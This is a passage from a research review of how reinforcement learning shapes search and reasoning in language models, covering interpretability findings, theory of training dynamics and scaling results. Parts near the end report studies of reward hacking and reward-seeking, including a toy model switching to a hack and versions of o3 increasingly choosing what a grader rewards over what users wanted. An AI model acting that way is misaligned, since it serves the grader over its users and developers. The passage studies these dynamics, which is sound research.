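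The reported recovery of over 99% of the gain is based on a ratio of accuracies, which overstates the share of the gain recovered. If training raises accuracy from 40% to 60%, a reconstruction that scores 59.4% has 99% of the final accuracy but 97% of the gain. The two measures differ more when training adds little. Even so, the contrast with supervised fine-tuning and distillation is striking. Both changed the weights by 10 to 100 times as much as reinforcement learning did, and no single component reproduced the effect of either.

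Such a simple change could still link existing abilities into a new procedure, as could the small adjustments that Nguyen and colleagues found. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a random 1% or less of the weights matches training all of them. If many random subsets work equally well, the weights that changed in one run are a poor guide to how the model works, including where it carries out a search.

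*The Path Not Taken* (2025) similarly treats the apparent concentration of changes in a few weights as a surface artifact. It reports that reinforcement learning updates avoid the directions that dominate the pretrained weights, whereas supervised fine-tuning targets them.

Researchers can also steer a model without changing its weights, by adding a chosen vector to its activations while it runs. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that training a single vector for one layer often recovers a substantial part of the gain from full training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* steered base models with vectors for different categories of reasoning, which closed about 76% of the gap to models trained by reinforcement learning applied directly to the base models. For models distilled from R1, steering closed at most 15% to 20% of the gap, and essentially none for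 the two smallest. The base models could therefore already do much of what reinforcement learning made them do, while distillation added more that was new. These tests used mathematics problems, not search puzzles.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for attention heads that become active only after training. They estimated which connections between a model's parts most affect its output, and compared the resulting circuits before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on reasoning traces added many heads, most of which stayed active. GRPO added few, and their number rose and fell with the reward. They call this a "dynamic search", which refers to how training adds and drops heads, not how the trained model solves a problem.

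It is unclear whether these heads do the reasoning. When the researchers switched off the new heads in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, its score on AIME 2024 fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the score rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. Their method for finding the heads included contrasting openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem" with more formal ones, so some of the heads may control how a response begins. Openings are important too, since Wang and colleagues found that the first two tokens can bring out much of a model's reasoning ability.

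### The features behind an 80% recovery

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tried to identify what changes inside a model during training, in terms a person can interpret. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Separately trained dictionaries number their features differently, so the team trained one dictionary on activations from all 13 checkpoints of a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which let them follow each feature through training.

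Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps. About 86% of the total increase in their strength happened in the first 50 of 600 training steps. Du and colleagues added the strengthened features to the original model's activations and report that this recovered around 80% of the performance gain. Their more detailed results, in percent, show what the gain consisted of.

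| | Correct in the required format | Correct in any format | Uses the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Original model with added features | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After GRPO | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

GRPO more than tripled the score in the first column, but the number of correct answers in any format rose only slightly, well within sampling error. Training had mostly taught the model to put its answers where the grader checks for them, and the added features had the same effect. After 2,000 further steps, accuracy in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved more than the format.

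Another set of features seems to support arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy on school word problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point. But activating the arithmetic features in the original model added only about 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. These features stayed active as the trained model wrote but faded in the original model. Activating them by a fixed amount at every token may help less than activity that responds to each step of a calculation.

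These findings don't rule out changes to search. The main measurements came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so they could easily miss a feature that becomes active only after a failed attempt. The dictionary also left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained.

### The missing parts of the search

Checking against the goal is the only part of a Countdown search that these studies trace to particular components. Nobody has shown in the same detail how a trained model proposes an expression or chooses between branches.

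In the example from Lee and colleagues, the model's first four attempts go through every combination of plus and minus in a fixed order. The third gives 34, only 6 away from the target, but the fourth gives 74. The model seems more likely to be working down a list than using the size of each miss to choose its next proposal, though one transcript can't show how it usually behaves.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction in the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B that causes backtracking when added to the version distilled from R1, but not when added to the base model itself. The direction existed before distillation, which apparently connected it to a new behavior. This helps explain what triggers backtracking, but not how the model picks its next attempt. The distilled model also learned from written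 traces rather than from reward.

Researchers have found more complete mechanisms in toy networks. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) cites earlier work that found a circuit for backward chaining in a transformer trained to find paths through trees. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a planning mechanism in a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Language models are much harder to analyze, which may partly explain the lack of similar results for them.

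### Countdown without written attempts

Another way to study internal search is to stop a model from writing any failed attempts. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained transformers from scratch on 500,000 Countdown puzzles. Each model read the puzzle and eight pause tokens, which gave it extra computation but no information, and then had to write a solution directly. A standard transformer solved 33.1% of the test puzzles. A blind guess on a four-number puzzle would succeed less than 1% of the time.

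When the models failed, they usually made the mistake in the last equation, writing a false sum that ended in the target, as if they detected only then that their earlier steps could not reach it. Teoh and colleagues reduced these errors by also training the model to predict its own next hidden state, which raised accuracy to between 54.8% and 58.7%. Ordinary training therefore fails to teach much of the foresight these models can learn. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) reports a similar gain on Sudoku, from 15% to 35%, after training a model to look ahead in its hidden states.

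These scores do not show whether the models search or have good heuristics. Teoh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simpler task, in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model must write out the path that reaches a given endpoint. Only the first step requires looking ahead. During training, the model sees the correct earlier steps, so it can predict each later step by following the only connection that continues the path. It can get nearly every token right this way and still have to guess the first step. Standard transformers tend to learn this shortcut.

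*RLiD* provides evidence from pretrained models trained by reinforcement learning. The model's input is the numbers, the target and a menu of moves, such as combining the first and third numbers by subtraction. It picks a move in a single pass, without writing any reasoning, and a program carries it out. The model makes two or three moves per puzzle and cannot undo them.

| Model | Method | Puzzles solved |
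|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Picks from a menu of moves | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Picks from a menu that shows each move's result | 44.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Picks from a menu of moves | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Writes a full expression | 50.0% |

The first two models trained on the same number of episodes, but accuracy was nearly five times as high with a menu that shows the results. Such a menu does one step of lookahead for the model, so the 1.5-billion-parameter model evidently struggles to work out the consequences of many moves in one pass. This fits the lookahead bottleneck that Park, Kaur and Arora found in a model of the same size.

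The newer 2-billion-parameter model did almost as well without writing as with it. This is the best sign in these results that a small model can do much of the computation internally. But there was only one run of each kind, and the menu version trained on more episodes. The puzzles also had only three or four numbers, so good heuristics could explain the result instead.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 108 of 256 puzzles when it was shown the results of its moves. An exact solver found that 281 of its 667 choices (42%) left the target within reach. At least 223 of those must belong to the solved puzzles, since each takes two or three good choices in a row. That leaves at most 58 for the 148 failures, so the model lost at least 90 of them on the first choice. A model with limited lookahead would fail there, but so would one using a heuristic, because the first choice also offers the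 most options. Letting another version write up to 64 tokens before each choice did not help, as it solved 107 puzzles.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that hidden states often carry a decisive part of the computation before it appears in the text. Its evidence includes models whose hidden states predict whether a later answer will be correct. This result is compatible with internal search, but a model could also represent that its first guess is probably right without evaluating any alternatives.

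### A causal test for internal search

Finding information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. *Where's the Plan?* demonstrates this with rhyming couplets. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models it tested, a probe at the end of the first line could predict the rhyme that would end the second. The study then used activation patching to replace the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In the other models, almost nothing changed, although the probes had found the same kind of information in them.

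A similar test could separate internal search from a shortcut on Countdown. Take the numbers 9, 5 and 2 and the target 13. The only solution is 9 × 2 − 5. A model that searches internally might also compute 9 × 5 = 45 and reject it because 45 and 2 can't make 13. A model with a shortcut would go from the numbers and the target to "9 × 2" without evaluating 9 × 5.

Changing the numbers in the prompt would not separate the two, since both models would respond. A researcher would have to change the internal result instead:

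1. Train probes to find where the model represents 45 before it writes anything.
2. Replace that representation with one for 15, taken from another puzzle. The branch now appears to work, because 15 − 2 = 13.
3. Repeat the test with 25 in place of 15. No operation on 25 and 2 gives 13, so the branch should still fail.

If the model evaluates this branch, it should switch to "9 × 5" when the false result is 15 but not when it is 25. If both replacements make it switch, the patch probably just draws the model's attention to that pair of numbers. If neither does, the model may be using a shortcut, or the researcher may have changed a copy of the number that the model doesn't use. The test would need many puzzles, including some in which the altered branch looks unlikely at first sight.

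A switch would show that the model evaluates at least one candidate it doesn't write. To show that it looks further ahead, the same intervention would have to work on results two or three moves deep. It would be easier to start with the components that Lee and colleagues found. If the "solved" vectors respond to a correct result before the model has written it, the model may use the same check for candidates it never writes.

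## Mathematical theory of how reward produces search

Theorists start from an untrained model and an update rule and try to prove which procedure training will produce, whereas interpretability researchers look for the procedure in a model that is already trained. To keep the mathematics manageable, theorists study transformers with one or two layers on tasks such as finding a path through a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by links. Others do not model the network and instead describe how any behavior becomes more or less common during training. Their results apply more easily to pretrained models, but these theorists assume the behavior has already appeared.

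### Following a chain

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task with two separate chains of nodes. The prompt lists the links of both chains in arbitrary order and then names a starting node. The model must find the last node of the chain that contains the starting node. It writes one node after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it earns a reward only if that end is the correct node.

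A transformer with a fixed number of layers provably cannot always solve this task in a single step, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. It can solve the task by writing out intermediate nodes, and there is more than one way to do this. For example, a model that mostly steps backward and only occasionally forward takes many steps but still reaches the right node. Even so, policy gradient (the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO) led the one-layer model studied to the efficient solution, which follows the chain forward one link at a time.

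The proof requires that enough training examples start near the end of a chain. The model then learns in a reasonable time and can also handle starting nodes much farther from the end. If too few examples start near the end, the model's responses hardly change even after exponentially long training.

A model that writes nodes at random is right half the time. If it starts one link before the end, a forward step raises its chance of success from 50% to 100%, so the reward favors forward steps. If it starts at the beginning of a long chain, one forward step leaves the chance at 50%. The model may step forward later, but it is as likely to do so on the wrong chain as on the right one, so the rewards cancel out.

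This proof shows that a reward for answers can teach a model to write useful intermediate steps. It offers little evidence about search, because the chains have no forks and the efficient solution never has to reject a candidate. The model also uses a simplified form of attention and must start with some competence for the reward to amplify.

### Searching a hidden tree

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to learned search. Their agent explores a tree it cannot see in advance. At each node it learns only whether the node is a fork, a dead end or the goal. It can move down to one of $k$ branches or back up, and repeating a move from the same node ends the episode. The only reward is for reaching the goal.

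A small transformer with two attention heads can solve this task by depth-first search. One head looks up which branches the agent has already tried at the current node, and the other detects failure and triggers a step back up. Yang and colleagues proved that policy gradient produces this mechanism without any demonstrations if training proceeds in two stages:

1. On trees with one level of branches, the model learns to leave dead ends and not to repeat a branch.
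2. On trees with two levels, it learns to leave a fork once it has tried every branch there.

After these two stages, the model also succeeds on deeper trees. Starting with shallow trees makes early rewards common. With three branches at each fork, an agent choosing among its four actions at random goes straight to the goal in a quarter of episodes on a one-level tree, but in only about one in a thousand on a five-level tree.

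The proof also covers trees in which some branches are more likely to contain the goal. If the reward shrinks with every step, the model learns to try the more likely branches first. Suppose there are two branches and the goal is in the left one 80% of the time. Trying left first takes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 moves on average, because after a wrong choice the model has to move back up and then down the other branch. Trying right first takes 2.6. Both orders always find the goal, so a reward for success alone doesn't favor the faster one. In Countdown experiments, the limit on response length may have some of the same effect as a shrinking reward, since a model that tries poor candidates first will run out of space more often.

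This is the clearest proof that reward can produce a procedure in which failures determine the next attempt. But Yang and colleagues simplified the attention heads so that they could learn little besides the two lookups. The environment also signals when the agent has reached a dead end, whereas a model playing Countdown has to judge its own results. The generalization to deeper trees depends on every fork working the same way, but each Countdown move changes the available numbers.

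### Depth and lookahead

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* asks how far a model can look ahead before it writes its next step. Here the prompt lists all the links of a graph, and the model must find a path from one node to another. A transformer with $k$ layers, where $k$ is at least 3, can check whether a candidate next node leads to the target within a horizon of

$$L=1+2^{k-3}$$

steps, counting the step to the candidate itself. That gives 2 steps for three layers, 5 for five layers and 129 for ten. The distance grows so quickly because each added layer can combine two stretches of path that earlier layers have found, which doubles the reach.

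On this account, depth alone would not stop an ordinary language model from looking three moves ahead on Countdown. However, the researchers chose the weights by hand, so the result shows what a transformer of a given depth could do but doesn't imply that training would find those weights. The construction also needs wider activations as the number of nodes grows, and it reads the links between nodes from the prompt, whereas a Countdown model would have to compute the result of each move.

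The same paper does prove that a two-layer model can learn depth-first search, but from written search traces instead of reward. The first layer is fixed in advance, and the training traces all come from one graph whose nodes the researchers relabel in every possible way. The trained model makes valid moves on any graph with the same number of nodes. A computer has checked the proofs. In experiments with 16 nodes, a model trained this way learned early to make most moves correctly on unseen graphs. It took about 500 times as long to learn the hardest moves, where a node has a link back to the one the search came from.

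This is a theoretical counterpart of *Stream of Search*, in which a small model learned search from traces. It doesn't explain how zero-RL could produce search in a model that has seen no traces.

### Planning on a fixed graph

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, compared ways of training a model to find paths in a fixed graph. The prompt names only the start and the target, so the model has to store the graph's links in its weights.

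Supervised fine-tuning provably makes the model choose each next node as often as that node followed the same combination of current node and target in the training paths. For combinations missing from the data, the model's choice is arbitrary. Policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise has the same loss as fine-tuning on the model's own correct paths. Policy gradient's advantage is that the model keeps generating new paths, so its training data can come to include routes absent from the original examples.

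Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, training keeps reducing the variety of paths the model explores, even after it answers every training problem correctly. The penalty preserves some variety but can reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues also studied Q-learning, which trains the model to estimate how much reward it can still expect after each possible next step. Q-learning can keep several correct paths available, but only if the reward also depends on individual steps. If the reward depends only on the outcome, the estimates become biased.

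The loss of variety resembles the falling pass@k that Yue and colleagues found in pretrained models. However, the theory is seriously limited as an account of search because it assumes that the next step depends only on the current node and the target. Such a model has no record of the branches it has already tried, so it cannot use a failure to choose its next attempt. It learns something like a map with directions from each node to the target. The experiments, including those on Blocksworld, a benchmark about stacking colored blocks, used a one-layer transformer.

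### The covariance rule

The other approach tracks how frequent a behavior is, whatever mechanism produces it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) showed that this frequency follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average value.

Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of a response $y$, and let $s(y)$ be 1 if the response contains the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The behavior's frequency is then $p=\sum_y \pi(y)s(y)$. An update multiplies each response's probability by some factor $\omega(y)$. The new probabilities must still add up to 1, so the average of $\omega$ is 1, and the change in frequency is

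$$\Delta p=\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s]=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s).$$

A behavior becomes more common if the responses that contain it gain more probability than the others. This holds exactly for any behavior that can be measured from the text alone. An internal feature of the model can have a different value on the same response after the update, so the full equation includes a second term for that change.

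To connect this with reward, suppose that a small update changes each response's probability in proportion to its advantage $A$, so that $\omega=1+\eta A$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Then

$$\Delta p=\eta\operatorname{Cov}(A,s)=\eta\,p(1-p)\,(\bar A_{\text{with}}-\bar A_{\text{without}}),$$

where the last two terms are the average advantages of responses with and without the behavior.

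The four rollouts for the Countdown puzzle with target 32 had advantages of +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Suppose that the first, which was correct, and the fourth, which ran out of space, both backtracked. The covariance between advantage and backtracking is then (1.73 − 0.58) / 4 ≈ 0.29. If these four were the only possible responses and $\eta$ were 0.1, backtracking would rise from 50% to about 52.9%. If only the fourth had backtracked, the covariance would be about −0.14 and backtracking would become rarer. If all four had backtracked, the rate of backtracking would not change.

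The rule does not depend on what caused the success. If correct responses contain the word "wait" more often than incorrect ones, training makes the word more common even if it contributes nothing. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. An increase in backtracking during training is therefore weak evidence that backtracking helps, unless an experimenter also adds or removes it, as Gandhi and colleagues did.

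The factor $p(1-p)$ also explains why a behavior can seem to appear suddenly, as searching did in the hypothetical model. That model solves a puzzle in 30% of the responses in which it searches and 5% of the rest. If the advantage is the reward minus its average, the frequency of searching grows by about 0.0025 per unit of $\eta$ when the model searches in 1% of responses. The growth is about 25 times as fast, at 0.0625, when it searches in 50%.

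### Rare behaviors

The covariance rule describes the average over all possible responses, but GRPO samples only a few at a time. A behavior with frequency $p$ appears at least once in a group of $G$ rollouts with probability $1-(1-p)^G$. With four rollouts, a behavior with a frequency of 0.1% appears in about 0.4% of groups, one at 1% in about 4%, and one at 10% in about 34%. In the other groups, the update has no example of the behavior to reinforce.

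The behavior must also succeed in at least one rollout while another fails. If a habit appears in 0.1% of rollouts and 30% of those are correct, about one in 830 groups of four rollouts contains a successful example of it. For locked chests, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues add up these chances over a whole run. These percentages describe rollouts, so they cannot be compared directly with the 1% exposure threshold that Zhang and colleagues found for pretraining data.

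How quickly a rare behavior spreads also depends on how the update changes probabilities. The covariance rule assumes that each response gains in proportion to its advantage. If instead a single parameter controls how often the model searches, and training follows the ordinary gradient of the reward, the gradient is itself proportional to $p(1-p)$. This factor then appears twice, so the search frequency $p$ grows in proportion to $[p(1-p)]^2$. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same squared factor for a model that chooses between valid and invalid strategies.

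The table compares how long a behavior takes to reach 50% under each assumption. The units are arbitrary, and the behavior's advantage stays constant.

| Starting frequency | Covariance rule | Gradient on a single number |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 13 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1,013 |

A habit that starts out ten times rarer takes only slightly longer to spread under the covariance rule, but about ten times as long under the other rule. Neither rule describes a language model exactly, because the model's responses share billions of parameters and GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes. The starting-probability experiments by Clay and colleagues, in which one model made no progress for 40 steps and then learned almost perfectly, are compatible with both rules. Measuring how long a habit takes to spread from several starting frequencies would show which rule is closer.

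A penalty for drifting from the reference copy adds a limit that longer training cannot overcome. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the final frequency of a strategy satisfies

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{final}})=\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{start}})+\frac{\rho}{\beta},$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $\rho$ measures how strongly the reward favors the strategy and approaches 1 when the penalty is weak. With $\beta=0.2$ and $\rho$ taken as 1, training multiplies the odds by about 148. A strategy that starts at 10% would end at 94%, but one that starts at 1% would end at 60% and one at 0.1% at only 13%. Two models could therefore end up with very different amounts of search after the same training, even if searching helped both equally.

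### Competing strategies

Search also competes with the model's other behaviors. The alignment research group Geodesic studied a toy model in which a policy chooses among three actions, each with its own adjustable number. The gradient for each number is the action's probability times its advantage. If two actions earn the same reward, the one that starts out more common gets the larger update, so its lead grows. If they start out equally common, chance in the first few samples can decide which one wins, especially with small batches and large steps.

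In another of Geodesic's examples, one strategy does a task properly and succeeds 80% of the time, while a hack always gets the reward. If the hack starts out rare, the model first learns to do the task properly, then switches to the hack after enough further training.

The same reasoning applies to heuristics and search. Suppose a model uses a heuristic in 30% of its responses and searches in 1%, and that the heuristic solves 80% of puzzles and search solves all of them. Every other response fails. The average reward is 0.25, so the update for the heuristic is 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.165 and the update for search is 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075. The heuristic's update is 22 times larger, although search is the better strategy. Once the heuristic dominates, search has an advantage of only about 0.2 and is still rare, so the average reward barely rises for a while. If training on Countdown behaves like this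 toy model, a plateau would be poor evidence that the model will never learn to search.

This result depends on representing the policy with a separate number for each action. Under the covariance rule, two equally rewarded behaviors would keep the same relative frequencies, except for sampling noise, and search would grow proportionally faster than the heuristic. Geodesic lists other ways of representing the policy as an open question and warns that its simulations prove nothing about language models.

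Training can also make a strategy less frequent even if it often gives correct answers, because its advantage depends on how well the alternatives do. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives equations similar to those for competing species and concludes that training can reduce the use of correct strategies that are less general. Suppose that searching lowers accuracy on easy puzzles from 95% to 85%, because some searches run out of space, and raises it on hard puzzles from 0% to 20%. If the model searches equally often on both kinds, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for its puzzle, searching becomes less frequent whenever more than two thirds of the puzzles are easy.

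That seems to conflict with the proof by Ran-Milo and colleagues, which needs easy examples. But in their task, easy and hard examples require the same forward step, so practice on one helps with the other. On easy Countdown puzzles, a model may instead be rewarded for a shortcut that fails on hard ones. So whether easy puzzles help a model learn to search should depend on whether solving them requires some search.

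### Why varied training may favor general strategies

Training on one problem also changes a model's behavior on others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a strategy's log-odds (the logit above) change on a new prompt by a fixed fraction of their change on the trained prompt. If the fraction is one half and the log-odds rise by 5 on the trained prompt, they rise by 2.5 on the new one, which is enough to raise a strategy's probability from 1% to about 11%.

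*Physics of RL* uses transfer of this kind to ask when a model will learn a general strategy instead of a separate skill for each training environment. Its example is reward-seeking, in which the model reasons about how it will be graded and acts on that. Three quantities decide the outcome:

- the skill gap, or how much better the general strategy is at earning reward to begin with
- the learnability of each approach, or how fast it improves with practice
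- the transfer of each approach from one environment to another

In a single environment, the general strategy beats the local skill if it starts out better and the local skill doesn't improve too fast, or if it starts out worse but improves fast enough to catch up. Adding environments usually favors the general strategy. Suppose a fixed amount of training is divided equally among $N$ environments, local skills don't transfer, and half of each improvement in the general strategy carries over to the other environments. With one environment, both get the full benefit of the training. With ten, each local skill gets 10% of the practice, while the general strategy gets the equivalent of 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 55% in every environment.

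In the simulations, the rarer a strategy was at the start, the more environments it needed to win, and the boundary between winning and losing was roughly a straight line on log-log axes. The result held when environments differed, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills.

The post notes that its argument could apply to other patterns of reasoning that help in many environments, such as search. Hubinger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about task diversity by asking which model would score best. *Physics of RL* adds a reason why training might move toward that model. If so, results from Countdown alone are a poor guide to what varied training would produce, because training on a single puzzle reinforces local heuristics often enough for the model to learn them.

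The model's assumptions that each response uses either the general strategy or the local skill, and that improving one doesn't improve the other, fit search badly. In practice, a better heuristic usually improves the search too. A reader of the post objected that the model includes no cost for acquiring a skill. Another pointed out that arithmetic also generalizes well, so varied training might favor many general abilities besides reward-seeking.

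*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a more formal account. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

### Tests on language models

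The covariance rule has the most direct tests. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt said that another person had suggested one of four answers, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When the training hints were right 25% of the time or less, the models did not become more likely to follow them. The Price equation accounted for the changes to within about three percentage points.

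Soubki and colleagues also followed 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base over 20 steps of GRPO on school word problems. The estimated changes had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones. The equation is true by definition and the estimates use the model's probabilities after each update, so this close agreement is not very surprising. They describe the method as accounting, not forecasting. A more informative finding is that features associated with correct answers before training generally became stronger, while those associated with wrong answers became weaker. Most of these changes happened in the first three to five steps, but accuracy kept rising afterwards.

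The hint experiment also shows that the same reward can favor different procedures. When the hints were accurate, copying them was an easy way to earn the reward, and the models came to rely on copying even where it gave wrong answers. Training on puzzles that a heuristic usually solves could discourage search in the same way.

Tests of the other theories are less complete. Ran-Milo and colleagues report that experiments with Qwen-based models on mathematics support their account of easy examples, but these models could already reason in steps. Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), cited by Geodesic, fine-tuned models on mixtures of behaviors and found that reinforcement learning could then produce dynamics like those in Geodesic's toy model. Apollo Research reports that its decomposition holds across several training pipelines and models. None of these experiments tests whether reward can create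 backtracking in a pretrained model that lacks it, a possibility the proof for hidden trees might suggest.

The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught them that their grader would reward one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. It was a training-course project that tested one model, so it is weak evidence against a general trend, and o3 and Olmo 3 differ in many ways besides their reinforcement learning. Neither study varied the number of training environments while holding everything else constant, so neither directly tests the prediction about varied training.

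## Comparisons across model sizes, up to frontier training runs

Most controlled experiments on learned search used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Experiments on larger models have confirmed that rewarding correct answers raises accuracy, and have made the size of the gain partly predictable. There is much less evidence on how a model's habits or its way of searching change with size.

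### One recipe from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied the same GRPO recipe to Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes. They trained base and instruction-tuned versions on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, repeated each setting three times, and measured the share of 500 new problems that each model got wrong. With both axes on logarithmic scales, this loss $L$ fell roughly along a straight line:

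$$\log L=-k(N)\log X+E(N),\qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}.$$

Here $N$ is the size of the model, $X$ is the amount of computation or training data, $k$ is how quickly the model learns, and $E$ sets the height of the line. If $k$ were 0.1, ten times as much training would multiply the loss by about 0.79, so a model that got 60% of problems wrong would get about 48% wrong. Larger models learn faster, but $k$ levels off toward a limit as size increases. If $N_0$ were 8 billion, a value made up for illustration, $k$ would be at 80% of its limit for a 32-billion-parameter model and 90% for a 72-billion-parameter model.

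Tan and colleagues fitted the formula to the models with up to 32 billion parameters and closely predicted $k$ for the 72-billion-parameter model. This was a fairly easy test, because that model is only 2.25 times the size of the next largest and $k$ changes little in that range. The formula also has no rule for $E$, so it predicts how fast a larger model improves but not where it starts. It fitted Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters equally well, although the largest reached only about 50% accuracy, versus 59% for the largest Qwen model.

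Some effects appeared only in the larger models. Up to 32 billion parameters, a larger model did better than a smaller one on the same computing budget, but the 72-billion-parameter model at first trailed the 32-billion one, which could take more training steps. Training on mathematics also lowered the larger models' scores on zebra puzzles, which are logic puzzles solved from a list of clues. An experiment on small models alone would have missed this drop. *Logic-RL* found that training a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles improved its mathematics, so transfer in one direction doesn't reliably predict transfer in the other.

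### Predicting the rest of a run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested whether the early part of a training run predicts the rest. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), about four times as many as R1-Zero. They described accuracy $R_C$ after an amount of computation $C$ with an S-shaped curve:

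$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

The curve starts at $R_0$ and levels off at a ceiling $A$. It reaches half of its gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets its steepness. The formula of Tan and colleagues has no ceiling, so the loss it predicts keeps falling toward zero. The two curves can look alike over part of a run, but they give different predictions for much longer training.

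For a model with 8 billion parameters, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted accuracy up to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted accuracy up to 45,000. However, the curve for one model does not predict the curve for another. Scout had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the training. Khatri and colleagues did not provide a formula that connects different sizes, which they left to future work.

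Pretraining is easier to predict across sizes. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes how the Ling 2.0 team ran tests at five sizes from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, predicted the final training loss to within 0.01, and used such results to design a trillion-parameter model.

The S-shaped curve also fails for unstable recipes, and some settings broke down after about 4,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because early results made the curves unreliable. At about $2 per GPU-hour, the price implied by DeepSeek's costs for R1-Zero, the $30 Countdown run of *TinyZero* would have taken about 15 GPU-hours, or about a hundredth of that excluded period. The comparison is rough because the models, chips and tasks differ, and a narrow puzzle takes less training than competition mathematics.

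Early results can also favor the wrong recipe. Suppose two recipes start at 30% accuracy and have a steepness of 1.5. The first has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half its gain after 1,000 hours, while the second has a ceiling of 60% and takes 4,000 hours to get halfway. After 1,000 hours the first leads 40% to 33%, but after 16,000 hours it trails 50% to 57%. Khatri and colleagues saw this pattern with longer responses and with larger batches, both of which slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling.

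In another comparison, computing the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so a plateau can come from rounding errors rather than a limit on what the model can learn. An early lead also may not last, as with Kim and colleagues' primed Qwen model.

Neither formula can tell a model that searches from one with good heuristics, since both could follow the same accuracy curve.

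### Habits in models of different sizes

Clay and colleagues found that suppressing a behavior before reinforcement learning prevented models from learning it across a modest range of sizes, from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest models have also shown weak results outside puzzles. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on tool use brought limited gains to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and substantial gains to larger ones, up to 14 billion. As with Countdown, the training method may explain this difference as much as model size does.

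Other findings depend on size. In *Echo Chamber*, a larger model converged on a different answer format from a smaller one pretrained on the same data. Kou and colleagues found a similar reversal between sizes in Qwen3.5, a newer model family. The table gives uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens.

| Model | Base model | After all further training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2.21 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.39 | 0.72 |
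| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.18 | 1.68 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.97 | 1.43 |

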